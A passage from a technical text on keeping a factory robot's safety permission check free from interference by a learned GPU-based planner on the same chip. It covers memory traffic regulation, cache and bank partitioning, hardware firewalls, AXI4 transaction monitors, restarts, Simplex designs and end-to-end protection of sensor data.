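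A larger obstacle is that MemGuard limits the traffic of CPU cores, whereas a robot's planner runs mostly on the GPU. Zhang and Ma report that operating-system regulation on GB10 cannot observe GPU traffic. They also found that the firmware offers no counters for traffic at the memory controller and does not enable MPAM, Arm's hardware feature for monitoring and dividing memory resources. MemGuard, which saved the drone, would therefore not restrain a planner on this chip.

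Pausing the planner whenever the check has to run can fail to prevent missed deadlines. Zhang and Ma tried this with the pause command of SGLang, the software that ran their models. Deadline misses still reached 84.8 per cent, because the command takes effect only after the current pass finishes. A pass takes about 70 milliseconds for one token and 285 for an image, while the CPU tasks had deadlines of 45 to 70 milliseconds.

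Their own scheduler, Ripple, divides each pass into small pieces, such as one layer of the network, and calculates how much data each piece will read. It then gives every CPU job an allowance, the amount of data the GPU may read while the job runs:

allowance = (deadline − time the job needs alone) / delay per gigabyte of GPU traffic

Suppose a job has a deadline of 50 milliseconds and takes 30 when it runs alone, and each gigabyte that the GPU reads delays it by 5 milliseconds. The GPU may then read at most 4 gigabytes before the job finishes. Ripple releases this allowance gradually and starts a piece of GPU work only if it fits within the remaining allowance of every running job. It keeps updating its estimate of the delay per gigabyte from how long recent jobs took.

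Ripple kept deadline misses below the 2 per cent target in all the combinations that Zhang and Ma tested, including two runs of an hour each. None of the other methods they compared did so consistently. But a 2 per cent miss rate is far too high for a permission path, because a check that runs 100 times per second could be late twice every second. The arm would keep stopping if permission expired whenever a check was late, and otherwise each late check would lengthen the response. Ripple's estimate comes from past jobs, so a new kind of traffic can make it wrong. Ripple also relies on changes inside the software that runs the planner, so a fault there could remove the protection when it is needed.

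### Limiting traffic in hardware

Benz and colleagues put the limits into hardware. AXI-REALM places a small unit between an initiator and the interconnect, where all of that initiator's requests have to pass. The unit has three parts:

- A burst splitter cuts long bursts into shorter ones, down to a single beat, so that other initiators get their turns sooner.
- A write buffer collects a write's data and forwards the request only once the data are complete, so that nobody can hold the write channel while waiting for data.
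- A budget counter measures how much data the initiator moves. When the initiator has used up its budget, the unit cuts it off until the next period.

Hardware does the counting, so periods can be much shorter than MemGuard's. Benz and colleagues tried periods from 50 to 1,600 clock cycles (0.05 to 1.6 microseconds at one billion cycles per second). The write buffer adds one cycle of delay. A related unit monitors for devices that stop responding, which is part of fault containment.

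The design was tested on Carfield, the research chip with a triple-lockstep island. One of the chip's general-purpose cores copied 1 kibibyte between two on-chip memories while an accelerator's DMA engine accessed one of them in bursts of 256 beats. The core ran at 1 per cent of the speed it had alone. When the splitter cut every burst to single beats, the core reached 68 per cent. Budgets that favoured the core raised this above 95 per cent but left less bandwidth for the accelerator.

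The budget period needs to be chosen carefully, because badly set limits can delay the program they are meant to protect. A core whose task repeated every 200 cycles kept over 93 per cent of its normal performance when the budget period was also 200 cycles. With a shorter period, the core used up its own budget partway through its work and slowed down.

Regulating the interconnect also can't prevent the accelerator from evicting the core's data from a shared cache. When the core's data came from external DRAM through a shared cache and the accelerator worked through 64 kilobytes, splitting raised the core's performance only from 4 to 23 per cent. When the accelerator worked through 16 kilobytes, the core reached 80 per cent because more of its data stayed in the cache.

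Benz and colleagues also ran two more realistic programs beside a machine-learning workload. An elevator controller, which mostly computes, did not slow down. A controller for a car's electric windows took up to 9.7 times as long, and burst splitting restored up to 99 per cent of its normal performance. The slowdown of a check therefore depends heavily on how often it accesses memory outside its private cache.

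The added hardware takes up less than 2 per cent of the chip, so area is a weak reason for a manufacturer to omit it. However, a robot builder can't add it to a finished SoC and has to rely on the manufacturer's controls, if there are any. These can be hard to use. Benz and colleagues cite a study of Arm's QoS-400 on one commercial chip, where controlling traffic required coordinating more than 30 settings.

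### A simple bound on the wait

With bursts of limited length and turns in rotation, a designer can calculate how long one access waits. Suppose *n* other initiators use the same path, none of their bursts is longer than *b* beats, and the path carries one beat per cycle. In the worst case, the check's access arrives just as its turn has passed, and every other initiator sends a full burst first:

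wait per access = *n* × *b* cycles

If the check makes *m* accesses one after another, the total wait is at most *m* × *n* × *b* cycles.

The measurements on Carfield fit the formula well. With one other initiator, the formula gives a wait of 256 cycles for full bursts and 1 cycle for single beats, a difference of 255. Benz and colleagues found that splitting the bursts cut the core's access time from 266 cycles to 11, also a difference of 255.

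For the arm, suppose the check needs 1 millisecond without interference and makes 10,000 accesses that leave its private cache. Three other initiators share the path, which carries one billion beats per second. With bursts of 256 beats, the check could wait 7.68 milliseconds in total and take 8.68. With single beats, it would wait 0.03 milliseconds and take 1.03.

Budgets give another limit, which does not depend on how many accesses the check makes. Let each of the other initiators move at most *q* beats per period *P*. The check may start in the middle of a period, so its run can overlap one more period than its length suggests. The longest time it can take is:

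*R* = *C*<sub>0</sub> + (⌈*R* / *P*⌉ + 1) × *n* × *q*

- *R* is the check's execution time with interference.
- *C*<sub>0</sub> is its worst-case execution time without interference.
- *n* × *q* is the time the others can occupy the path in one period, in cycles.

The equation can be solved for *R* in the same way as the response-time formula. Suppose the period is 10 microseconds and each of the three other initiators may send 2,000 beats per period, which takes 2 microseconds. Together they can occupy the path for 6 of every 10 microseconds, and *R* is 2.52 milliseconds. If their budgets added up to the whole period, the equation would have no solution, because the initiators could block the check forever.

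Both limits hold at once, so a designer who combines budgets with full bursts can claim 2.52 milliseconds instead of 8.68. This time replaces the check's *C* in the response-time formula, which then adds the wait for the processor.

The calculation holds only if the core gets its turn in every rotation, its own budget does not run out, and no initiator holds the write channel while its data are missing. *C*<sub>0</sub> must also include any cache misses that the planner can cause. Finally, the memory must transfer one beat per cycle, which is the condition that fails most easily. On-chip memory may sustain that rate, but DRAM can't for every pattern of requests.

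Sullivan and colleagues calculate how slow DRAM can get. In the worst case, every request needs a different row of the same bank, so the memory delivers only one 64-byte block per row change:

guaranteed bandwidth = 64 bytes / row-change time

At 60 nanoseconds per row change, the guaranteed bandwidth is about 1.07 gigabytes per second. The measured figure on a Jetson AGX Orin, the generation before Thor, was 1.04 gigabytes per second, about half a per cent of the module's advertised peak of 204.8. Using four cores instead of one did not increase the measured bandwidth.

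This is a serious problem for a provable bound, because a program can delay others severely while moving few bytes, as long as it keeps hitting the right bank. A byte-counting budget that must hold for every access pattern therefore has to assume that the whole memory delivers about 1 gigabyte per second. At that rate, reading the 15.2 gigabytes that Qwen3-8B needs for a single token would take about 15 seconds.

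A planner that streams its weights spreads its requests over many banks, so its normal traffic is far from this worst case. Basing the budget on normal traffic would keep the planner usable, but the bound would then depend on how the planner accesses memory, which a new model, a software update or a bug can change.

Sullivan and colleagues propose giving each bank its own budget, which keeps traffic to that bank within what it can handle while leaving the others free. They built such a regulator into an open RISC-V design and simulated it on programmable chips. Compared with budgets for the memory as a whole, it gave the less critical programs 5.74 times the throughput on average, with the same protection for the critical ones.

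An operating system could instead reserve some banks for the check by controlling where data is placed in memory. This requires knowing which addresses belong to which bank. On the Jetson AGX Orin, the bank depends on eight combinations of address bits, which Sullivan and colleagues had to work out by timing pairs of reads.

### Keeping the check's data apart

The most reliable way to shorten the wait is to make fewer accesses to shared memory, for example by using a scratchpad. This is a small on-chip memory that software fills, unlike a cache, which hardware fills. No other program can evict its contents. If only the core running the check can reach the scratchpad, *n* is zero and the access time doesn't depend on the planner. The safety cores in the chip by Gurkaynak and colleagues have private scratchpads for both instructions and data.

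Whether a check can avoid the shared memory depends on its design. The obstacle map that Zhang and Ma ran moves about 1.1 gigabytes per run, while a program that controls a quadcopter moves at most 2 megabytes. A check that compares three distances with a stored stopping distance needs a few bytes. But Nesti and colleagues' rover derives those distances from 300,000 laser points, which take far more space, so the program that reduces the points to distances may need the shared memory even if the final comparison doesn't.

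If the data are too large for a scratchpad, a designer can partition the shared cache so that the planner can't evict the check's data. Many recent Arm chips can divide a cache into up to four parts in hardware. Pradhan, Ottaviano and colleagues tested this feature on three commercial chips, including the one in the Jetson AGX Orin, in *Arm DynamIQ Shared Unit and Real-Time* (2025). They found it effective, but how well it protected a program depended strongly on the type and intensity of the neighbouring program's workload.

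Some traffic bypasses the partitions. Arm's cores can send large writes past the shared cache directly to memory, where they compete with the check's reads. On Orin, software can partition the 2-megabyte cache of each four-core group in this way, but not the 4-megabyte cache that sits behind them.

Partitioning a cache divides its space, but programs can still delay each other's access to it. Like DRAM, a large cache consists of banks that can each handle a limited number of requests at a time. *Per-Bank Bandwidth Regulation of Shared Last-Level Cache for Real-Time Systems* (2024) describes an earlier experiment in which a program had its own core and its own part of the cache, yet ran up to 10 times slower when another program flooded the same cache bank with requests. The slowdown disappeared when the two programs used different banks. A cache partition can therefore prevent the planner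 from evicting the check's data, but it doesn't limit how long each access takes.

### All the measures on one chip

Gurkaynak and colleagues at ETH Zurich, the University of Bologna and other institutions built a chip that combines these measures, manufactured in a 16-nanometre process. Much like AXI-REALM, it has units that split bursts, buffer writes and enforce budgets. It also has a shared cache that software can partition and a 1-mebibyte shared scratchpad with two ports. Software can spread data across all the scratchpad's banks for speed, or assign separate banks to separate programs so that each has a private path.

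In one test, a time-critical task on a general-purpose core read external memory through the shared cache while another part of the chip moved bursts of data from the same memory. The task's latency rose to 225 times its undisturbed value. Splitting the bursts and limiting the traffic reduced this by a factor of 44.4, to about 5 times the undisturbed value. When the task also had more than half of the cache to itself, it reached 75 per cent of its undisturbed performance.

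Another test ran two of the chip's accelerators at the same time. One did time-critical work in a mode that runs cores redundantly to catch errors, while the other multiplied matrices. Both kept moving data in and out of the shared scratchpad, and the critical work ran 12.2 times slower than it did alone. Limiting the matrix accelerator's traffic brought the critical work back to 95 per cent of its normal performance but slowed the matrix work. With private paths to separate memory banks, both accelerators ran as fast as they did alone.

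Separating the data worked better than regulating a path that both sides used, and it did not slow the planner's side. However, each program can use only its own memory banks, so its data must fit in them.

These results are measurements, so they don't rule out a longer delay under other traffic. The tasks also didn't run on the chip's triple-lockstep safety cores. Those cores have private memory and would probably be delayed less, but Gurkaynak and colleagues report no interference test for them.

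As an example, we can apply such delays to the factory arm's check, which takes 1 millisecond of the 200-millisecond budget. The other steps take the remaining 199 milliseconds, and we assume that the permission does not expire.

| Condition (illustrative) | Check | Total response | Distance walked at 1.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interference | 1 ms | 200 ms | 320 mm |
| 2.5 times slower, as on GB10 | 2.5 ms | 201.5 ms | about 322 mm |
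| 225 times slower, no regulation | 225 ms | 424 ms | about 678 mm |
| Traffic regulated | about 5 ms | about 204 ms | about 327 mm |
| Traffic regulated, cache partitioned | about 1.3 ms | about 200 ms | about 321 mm |

The factor of 225 comes from a task that spends its time waiting for memory, on a research chip with a different kind of external memory from Thor's. A real check that also computes would slow down less under the same traffic. The table only illustrates how a delay of that size would affect the arm. The delay would more than double the distance a person covers before the arm stops, whereas the slowdown Zhang and Ma saw on GB10 would add about 2 millimetres.

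A permission that expires would prevent this longer response, but a check that takes 225 milliseconds could never renew it in time. The arm would stand still as long as the traffic continued, so the factory would still need traffic limits to keep the arm working.

Expiry also doesn't catch a scan that arrives late, and scans reach the check's memory through the shared interconnect. So even a check that runs entirely from a private scratchpad needs a guaranteed share of the path that brings in its data. On a drone or a car, the fallback controller's outgoing commands need the same guarantee.

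## Keeping planner faults out of the permission path

Traffic limits control how much data the planner moves, but not where it writes. A planner well within its bandwidth limit can still change the arm's stored stopping distance from 1.2 metres to 0.2, leave the interconnect waiting for a response that never arrives, or restart the whole chip. The arm's response bound holds only if none of these faults can disable the check.

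### What "separate" can mean

ISO 26262 defines freedom from interference as the absence of failures that cascade from one element to another and could violate a safety requirement. A planner bug that overwrites the stopping distance used by the check is such a failure. The check is still free from interference if the bug corrupts only its log file, because no safety requirement depends on that file.

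The same standard's definition of independence also excludes common-cause failures. A check that shares only a power supply with the planner can be free from interference but not independent, because a supply failure stops both without spreading from one to the other.

A fault containment region is a part of a system that keeps working correctly whatever fault occurs outside it, whereas ISO 26262's terms compare particular elements. A region that protects the permission check must therefore enclose everything the check needs to work. If the check runs on the planner's clock, a boundary around only the check's core and memory leaves out the clock it depends on.

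### Rushby's test for a shared computer

Aircraft makers faced the question of whether functions could safely share a computer long before robot makers did. Traditionally, the autopilot, the autothrottle and other functions each had their own computer, and faults rarely spread because the computers shared so little. Integrated modular avionics saves weight, space and money by running several functions on one computer system. *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (Rushby, 1999) proposed a "Gold Standard" for such systems. The shared system should keep faults from spreading as effectively as an idealized system in which each function has its own processor and peripherals, and dedicated lines carry all messages between functions.

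Nobody can run software on an idealized system, so Rushby adds a requirement that developers can test, which is that the behaviour and performance of the software in one partition must not depend on the software in the others. A developer could then test the arm's check without the planner and expect the same results with the planner running.

However, the check has to read the planner's proposals, so the planner always affects it in some way. Rushby acknowledges that the testable version needs more work for partitions that communicate. The original version suits the arm better because it lets the planner affect the check only through the proposals it sends over its line, even if they are bad.

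Rushby splits the requirement in two:

- Spatial partitioning means that software in one partition can't change another's software or private data, or command its private devices.
- Temporal partitioning means that software in one partition can't affect the service another gets from shared resources, including how soon and how regularly it gets it.

A shared chip can prevent timing interference only for some memory accesses. On the research chip by Gurkaynak and colleagues, other traffic still slowed reads from external memory after regulation, which fails a test that allows no effect on timing. Private paths to separate memory banks prevented any slowdown, and a private scratchpad might do the same for the permission check. For any other access, the designer has to accept a limited delay and include it in the bound on response time.

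Rushby leaves hardware failures out of the test because a function would be just as vulnerable to a broken processor if it had that processor to itself. This argument is fair for the check's own core but weaker for the planner's GPU. A short circuit in the GPU probably wouldn't affect a check on another chip, but it might affect one on the same die.

Partitioning also determines how much software engineers have to verify. Without it, a fault in minor software could make a critical function fail, so all the software on the computer needs the strictest assurance. Nobody can give a learned planner that assurance, so the safety case for a shared die depends on the barriers between the planner and the permission path.

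### Stray writes

Rushby attributes the loss of the Phobos 1 spacecraft to a keyboard buffer that overflowed into the memory of a critical flight control function. The usual barrier against such a write is a memory management unit (MMU), which compares every address a program uses with a table that only the operating system's kernel may change. If the planner's CPU code tries to write to the check's memory, the MMU blocks the write.

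When the planner and the check take turns on one core, the kernel also has to restore the core's registers at each switch. Rushby includes minor registers, such as the one that holds the floating-point mode. If the planner's code changes how the core rounds numbers and the kernel doesn't change it back, the check can compute a different distance from the same scan.

A core's memory protection covers only that core's own memory accesses. Cunha, Martins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reconfiguring System-Level Protection Through Bounded Delegation in RISC-V MCUs* that the protection units inside microcontroller cores do not cover transfers by DMA engines and accelerators. This is a serious gap for a learned planner, because the GPU generates the actions and writes to memory itself.

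Closing the gap requires a firewall in front of the memory. The hardware tags every transfer with an identifier that software can't forge, and the firewall checks the identifier and the address against its rules. On the arm's chip, one rule could reserve the check's scratchpad for the safety core, and another could let the GPU write to a small mailbox for proposed actions.

The planner must be able to write to the mailbox, so it could overwrite an action after the check approves it. The gate could then pass an unchecked action. The check should therefore copy the action into its own memory, examine the copy and forward the copy.

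The barrier can also develop a fault. If a cosmic ray flips a bit in an MMU that translates addresses, the MMU can send a program's correct writes to the wrong place every time. Rushby prefers a unit that only checks addresses. A flipped bit may then let the planner reach more memory than it should, but this does harm only if the planner also uses a wrong address. Limits wired permanently into the hardware would be better still.

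Software can provide a similar barrier. A tool inserts a check into the machine code before each memory access that it can't prove safe in advance. Rushby cites a slowdown of only 4 per cent, but a flipped bit can corrupt an address at a point where no inserted check will catch it. He calculates that this adds little risk. Suppose the arm's check shares a processor with *n* other functions of similar size. Let *p* be the probability that a bit flip hits any one of them, and *q* the probability that such a flip causes a write into some other function's memory. Bit flips are *n* times as likely to hit the other functions as the check, but only one in *n* of the resulting stray writes hits the check:

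risk to the check = *p* + (*n* × *p*) × *q* × (1 / *n*) = *p* × (1 + *q*)

A planner may be thousands of times larger than the check, but its size cancels out in the same way if stray writes are equally likely to land anywhere. Writes caused by software bugs often aren't spread evenly. A program that writes past the end of a buffer always overwrites whatever is stored after it, so if the check's data are there, the risk is far higher than the formula gives.

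### Changes to the protection settings

A firewall's protection depends on its settings, which some software has to be able to write. Cunha and colleagues surveyed microcontrollers from several large manufacturers, including Infineon, NXP and Renesas. These chips can restrict who may edit a protection rule, but they generally can't limit what the edited rule permits.

In one example, start-up code lets the program that downloads updates manage the rule for its own buffer. That program can then extend the rule to cover memory it was never meant to access. On chips where any single matching rule grants access, the program can also create a new rule that overlaps another program's memory.

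Cunha and colleagues propose giving every rule an owner and having the hardware reject any change that goes beyond the limits set by an earlier owner. The old rule stays in force until the new one passes this check. In their prototype, a firewall with eight rules needed 7.1 per cent more logic blocks and did not slow normal memory accesses.

The arm doesn't need that flexibility if its memory layout never changes. Before the planner starts, trusted start-up code can set the rules and lock them until the next reset. The lock should also cover power and clock settings. Jagtap, Abdi and colleagues (2018) warn in *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart* that on most commercial multicore chips, a fault in a core with the highest privilege can upset these settings for the whole platform. Such a fault could stop the check without writing to its memory.

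### Transactions that never finish

A device on the interconnect can accept a read request and then fail before it answers. AXI4 sets no deadline for the answer, so the interconnect can't distinguish a slow device from a failed one. Other requests can get stuck behind the missing answer, and the stall can spread to units unrelated to the fault. If the core running the check is one of them, it may wait forever, whatever its priority.

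*Scalable AXI4 Transaction Monitoring for Mixed-Criticality SoCs* (Liang, Benz and colleagues, 2026) presents a hardware monitor for this problem. The monitor sits between the interconnect and one device, observes every request to that device, and counts the cycles until the next expected step of each transfer. If a count passes its limit, or a transfer breaks the rules of AXI4, the monitor blocks new requests to the device and sends error responses to all pending ones. It also alerts the processor and, if the device caused the fault, requests a reset of that device. The blocking and error responses need no software, so they work even if the planner's operating system has crashed.

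Liang and colleagues built three versions, which differ in how closely they follow each transfer. The areas below are for monitors that can track 64 pending reads and 64 pending writes, and the detection times are for bursts of 32 beats.

| Version | What it times | Area (thousand gate equivalents) | Median detection time | Longest possible detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase-level | Each step of a transfer | 40.6 | 191 cycles | 349 cycles |
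| Channel-level | Progress on each channel | 25.7 | 213 cycles | 375 cycles |
| ID-level | Acceptance of the request, then completion | 4.4 | 712 cycles | 962 cycles |

The differences in detection time hardly matter for the arm, because its check has a millisecond and even 962 cycles take less than a microsecond at one billion cycles per second.

Answering the pending requests can take longer than detecting the fault. AXI4 has no way to end a read early, so an initiator that asked for 32 beats has to receive 32 beats, all marked as errors. For the two larger versions, and for bursts longer than one beat, this gives:

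time to free the interconnect ≤ detection time + pending reads × longest burst

With 64 pending reads of 32 beats each, the phase-level version needs up to 349 + 64 × 32 = 2,397 cycles to free the interconnect. The ID-level version, which is the smallest monitor, detects faults later but needs at most 1,058 cycles because it ends each read after a single beat. However, it works only with initiators that accept a one-beat response, and it doesn't detect missing beats if the transfer still finishes on time. It also gives engineers the least information about what went wrong.

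To test the monitors, Liang and colleagues simulated 1.2 million faults in an open RISC-V SoC, one per run. They disturbed stored bits and signals in a DMA engine and a memory controller. The monitors detected every fault that broke AXI4 rules or stalled a transfer, all within the calculated time limits.

This result counts only faults that this kind of monitor can detect. Between 81 and 95 per cent of the injected faults had no visible effect on the system. Of those that did, the phase-level version caught only 18 to 36 per cent, depending on where the fault occurred. The others left the transfers looking normal, and most were cases of silent data corruption, in which a well-formed transfer carries wrong data.

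The monitor would therefore free a check that is stuck waiting for its stopping distance, but it would let through a wrong stopping distance. Detecting that error requires an error-detecting or error-correcting code that stays with the data from source to destination.

Choosing the time limits is harder on a robot's main memory than it was in the test. Liang and colleagues set them somewhat above the delays they measured on a memory with a fixed access time, and saw no false alarms. They note that low-power DRAM, the type Thor uses, occasionally has much longer delays, so any limit is a statistical choice. If the limit is too tight, a burst of planner traffic could make the monitor cut the check off from a healthy memory.

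After a real fault, the check gets an error instead of its data. Liang and colleagues don't give a limit on how long software then takes to reset the device and restart its driver. On the arm, permission expires and the motors lose power. A drone's fallback controller would need another source for the same data.

### Resets

The usual fix for a hung planner is to restart it, but restarting the whole chip also takes down the permission path. Jagtap and colleagues mention that a board's output pins may carry invalid signals while it restarts, and that a separate chip can hold the last valid command until the board is running again. The arm's gate should instead cut power whenever the signal is missing or invalid.

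A separate reset for the permission path lets the planner's side restart while the permission check keeps running. If that restart also clears the firewall's rules, trusted code has to set them again before the planner runs.

If a partial reset interrupts a GPU write, the rest of the data never arrives, and the interconnect is left with an unfinished transfer. The chip therefore needs something like the AXI4 monitor at the boundary between the two sides. Without one, resetting the whole chip may be the only way to clear a deadlock on the shared interconnect, which would make the separate reset line useless.

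### A fail-safe in the same task as the throttle control

These barriers all separate one program or device from another. They can't protect a fail-safe from faults in the function it guards if both run in the same task. Such an arrangement was central to a lawsuit over Toyota's electronic throttle control.

In 2007, a 2005 Toyota Camry crashed in Oklahoma, killing a passenger and injuring the driver. The plaintiffs blamed unintended acceleration. Their software expert, Michael Barr, who had examined Toyota's source code, testified in 2013 that one task calculated the throttle angle and also ran many of the throttle's fail-safes. Corrupted memory, even a single flipped bit in the operating system's data, could stop this task while other software kept running. The throttle could then stay open with those fail-safes stopped. According to Barr, the watchdog would not reliably detect the failure,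 and a fail-safe outside the task depended on how the driver used the brake pedal.

NASA engineers had already studied Toyota's throttle system for the US road safety agency, NHTSA. In 2011, they reported finding no electronic flaw that could open the throttle far enough to explain the dangerous high-speed incidents, but cautioned that this did not prove such a failure impossible. NASA had assumed that the processor's main memory could detect and correct flipped bits. Barr testified that the memory in the 2005 Camry could not.

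The jury found Toyota liable and awarded 3 million dollars in compensation. The two sides settled before the jury decided on punitive damages. Toyota disputed that its software had caused the crash. A flipped bit in working memory leaves no trace once the power is off, so neither the verdict nor the NASA report establishes what happened in that car.

An engineer can judge where the fail-safes were placed without knowing what caused the crash. A fail-safe that runs inside a task stops when the task stops, so it can't respond to that failure, however rare it is. If Barr described the software correctly, those fail-safes had no freedom from interference. A throttle that closes unless a separate unit keeps renewing its permission to stay open would not have this weakness.

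### Moving the safety logic to dedicated hardware

The early Simplex designs separated their programs better but still ran them all on one processor and one operating system. Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues point out in *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* that if an operating system fault crashes the safety controller or the decision logic, the machine is no longer safe, even though both programs are correct.

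Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009), in *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety*, therefore put the safety logic on dedicated hardware. Their System-Level Simplex is meant to survive faults in the operating system, the middleware between it and the applications, and the microprocessor. They generate the circuit from a tool-checked description of the architecture. The circuit has no operating system that can crash and no other program that can overwrite its data.

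Bak and colleagues applied the design to an inverted pendulum and a cardiac pacemaker. In fault-injection tests on the pendulum, the design kept working despite faults in the software controller and the operating system. For the pacemaker, they compared the safety guarantees with those of a previous-generation device. The pendulum tests are good evidence that the design tolerates software faults. Protection against a faulty microprocessor depends more on how separate the hardware is, and would weaken if a manufacturer moved the safety circuit onto the microprocessor's die.

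Dedicated hardware can still contain design mistakes. *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture for Real-Time Embedded System Safety* (Bak, 2009) describes an industrial case study that uses model checking, an automated search through the states a design can reach, to verify the decision logic before turning it into a circuit. Model checking is practical only for simple logic, such as a circuit that compares a distance with a limit. Software that extracts the distance from 300,000 laser points is much harder to check.

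A dedicated circuit could sit on the planner's die. Jagtap and colleagues doubted in 2018 that most commercial multicore chips could isolate it well enough, because the cores share so much hardware, and concluded that full isolation takes two separate boards. A safety island with its own clock, reset and locked settings addresses part of this objection. The buyer needs to confirm with the manufacturer that a particular island has all three.

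### Restarting instead of separating

A second computer adds cost, so some researchers have tried to make a single computer safe by restarting it. A restart loads a clean copy of all the software, which removes many faults without anyone diagnosing them. The difficulty is keeping the machine safe while the computer restarts.

*ReSecure* (Abdi Taghi Abad, Hasan and Caccamo, 2016) still relied on a separate safety unit and restarted only the complex controller's computer. The test used a simulated laboratory helicopter, with the complex controller on a small Linux board and the safety controller on a PC. When a program that endlessly copied itself overloaded the board, the watchdog triggered a restart, and the board was working again in about 14 seconds, including 13 seconds of rebooting. The safety controller kept the helicopter within its limits throughout.

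The design by Abdi Taghi Abad and colleagues requires a watchdog that depends on the rest of the system only for power. Their prototype is weaker because it implements its timers in software on the board under attack, so an attacker with full control of that board could switch them off.

Abdi and colleagues then removed the separate unit. In their design, a small memory records when each safety task last finished and keeps that record through restarts. If a safety task does not finish within its worst-case response time, a hardware watchdog restarts the whole computer from a read-only copy, and all interrupted tasks run again. *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (2017) applies the restart approach to attacks on a single off-the-shelf computer.

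Rerunning tasks after a reboot can cause missed deadlines even if the reboot itself takes no time. In an example by Abdi and colleagues, three tasks, listed here from highest to lowest priority, share a processor. Each must finish before its next start.

| Task | Running time | Time between starts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 8 |
| C | 4 | 22 |

Without a restart, all three tasks meet their deadlines. Suppose the computer restarts just before time 10, when task A is about to finish, B has done 1 of its 2 units of work, and C has done 3 of its 4. All three have to start over, and A and B keep interrupting C. At time 22, C has again done only 3 units, so it misses its deadline. A designer therefore has to include both the reboot and the repeated work in the response time.

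Jagtap and colleagues include the reboot in the safety rule itself. Their actuators hold the last command while the computer restarts. The decision logic accepts a command from the complex controller, which may be a neural network, only if it meets three conditions:

- After one control cycle, the machine is in a state from which the safety controller can take over.
- If the computer restarts at the end of that cycle, the machine is still in such a state when the restart is complete.
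- The machine stays safe for the whole of that time.

The approach was tested on an inverted pendulum and a laboratory helicopter, with faults in the applications and the operating system. With a slower reboot, fewer states meet the conditions, and some machines may have none that do. A car at 30 metres per second would travel 390 metres during a 13-second reboot, with its steering and pedals fixed by the last command. A slow reboot is less of a problem for the arm, because its gate can cut the power and wait.

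Restarts also don't address some faults. Abdi et al. and Jagtap et al. assume that a fault can stop the safety software from producing output but can't change its logic or the output it produces. A stray write to the stored stopping distance breaks this assumption. The check still finishes on time, so the watchdog doesn't trigger a restart. A design that relies on restarts therefore needs the same memory protection as any other design that shares a computer.

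Jagtap and colleagues also assume that after each restart, the system runs without a fault long enough for the safety controller to send at least one command. If the planner crashes the computer every time it loads, the safety controller may never send that command. Starting the planner only after the safety controller has sent its first command would prevent this particular failure.

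## Shared sensor data and control of the actuators

A check with its own core, memory, clock and reset can still let the arm hit someone. If its latest scan was taken before the person arrived, the check will approve the movement. If the planner can send commands straight to the motors, the arm may make a movement that the check refused.

### Where a frame can go wrong

If the check and the planner share a camera, it sends each frame over a cable to the SoC, where an image signal processor corrects the colours, reduces noise and often crops or shrinks the picture. A DMA engine writes the result to a buffer in main memory, where both the planner and the check read it. Lidar (laser scanner) data normally skip the image processor but pass through the same memory.

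| Point on the route | Frame lost | Frame delayed | Frame altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cable | The connection drops out | The link sends the data again | Electrical noise flips bits |
| Image processor | It drops frames when overloaded | The frame waits behind other cameras' frames | A wrong crop setting cuts the person out |
| Write to memory | The DMA engine stops partway | Planner traffic holds up the write | Part of an older frame stays in the buffer |
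| Buffer | A newer frame replaces it too early | The check reads an old buffer | The planner writes over it |

Memory protection can keep the planner from writing to the buffer, but it doesn't prevent most of the other faults in the table.

The image processor is the hardest part to protect. It changes almost every pixel by design, so the camera's checksum no longer matches, and a checksum added after processing can't detect a mistake made during it. If the planner's software controls the crop setting, a bug there could crop a person out of every frame, and each frame would still arrive intact and on time. The designer therefore has to send raw frames to the check or treat the image processor and its settings as part of the permission path. Lidar data are easier to protect because they can travel unchanged from the sensor to the check.

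### Checksums, counters and age limits

The car industry has a standard way to protect data in transit. AUTOSAR's *FO PRS E2EProtocol*, a specification from a partnership that standardizes vehicle software, has the sender add control data to each message:

- The checksum is a number calculated from the whole message. If bits change on the way, the receiver's own calculation almost always gives a different number.
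- The counter goes up by one with each message. If it stays the same, the receiver has an old message again, and if it jumps, messages are missing.
- The data ID tells the receiver which data the message contains, so it can reject a valid message meant for another purpose.

The method also works between cores on one chip. AUTOSAR's *RS E2E* presents such mechanisms as a way to achieve freedom from interference between elements that share a communication route. They protect data only between the sender and the receiver, so the lidar itself should add the control data. As with proposed actions, the check should copy each scan to its private memory before verifying it.

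A scan can pass all of these tests and still be too old. Suppose the arm's lidar completes a sweep every 8 milliseconds and the transfer normally takes 2. A scan is then 10 milliseconds old when the check receives it, counted from the start of the sweep. If a fault in a shared queue delays each scan by 0.1 milliseconds more than the one before, the 500th scan, about 4 seconds later, is 60 milliseconds old on arrival. Its checksum is correct, the counter has gone up by one, and scans still arrive every 8.1 milliseconds, so no timeout triggers. In the extra 50 milliseconds, a person can walk 80 millimetres closer to the arm.

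A limit on the age of each scan catches this fault. The arm's time budget allows 20 milliseconds for sensing and transfer. Up to 8 milliseconds can pass before the beam next reaches the person, which leaves a maximum scan age of 12 milliseconds. The 21st delayed scan is 12.1 milliseconds old, so the check rejects it and the arm stops.

The counter is AUTOSAR's main protection against delay. A check that runs at regular intervals can detect a sudden delay because it finds the same number twice, but it can't detect a delay that builds up slowly. According to the specification, loss and delay may also go unnoticed if the check doesn't run regularly.

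An age limit on scans relies on synchronized clocks in the lidar and the check. If the planner's software can set either clock, a bug can make old scans look new. The check could instead send the lidar a fresh random number and accept only a scan that contains it. Such a scan can't be older than the request, so the check needs only its own clock, but the lidar has to support the exchange.

### No way around the gate

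The output condition requires that the planner be able to move the machine only through the gate and be unable to change what the gate lets through.

Suppose an arm's motor drives receive commands over a CAN bus, a pair of wires that connects controllers in many vehicles and machines. The check runs on a safety island and sends approved actions to the drives, but the planner's cores can also write to the SoC's bus controller. Although the planner normally sends its actions to the check, a bug or a forgotten test program could put a command directly on the bus. The drive would execute that command because a basic CAN message identifies its content but does not prove who sent it. This design fails the first part of the condition, however good the check is.

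A firewall rule that lets only the safety island use the bus controller would close this route. The designer could also place the gate between the SoC and the bus, so that the planner has no connection to the drives. Checksums and data IDs are weaker protection. They would expose most accidental messages, but a program with the right ID and the same software library could still produce a command that the drive accepts. To prevent that, the drives would have to require a code made with a secret key that the planner's cores can't read.

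A gate that cuts motor power does not need to block individual messages. If it doesn't block them, the planner's direct commands can still move the arm while permission lasts, so approving proposed actions is not enough. The check has to measure the arm's actual position and speed and withdraw permission while the arm still has room to stop.

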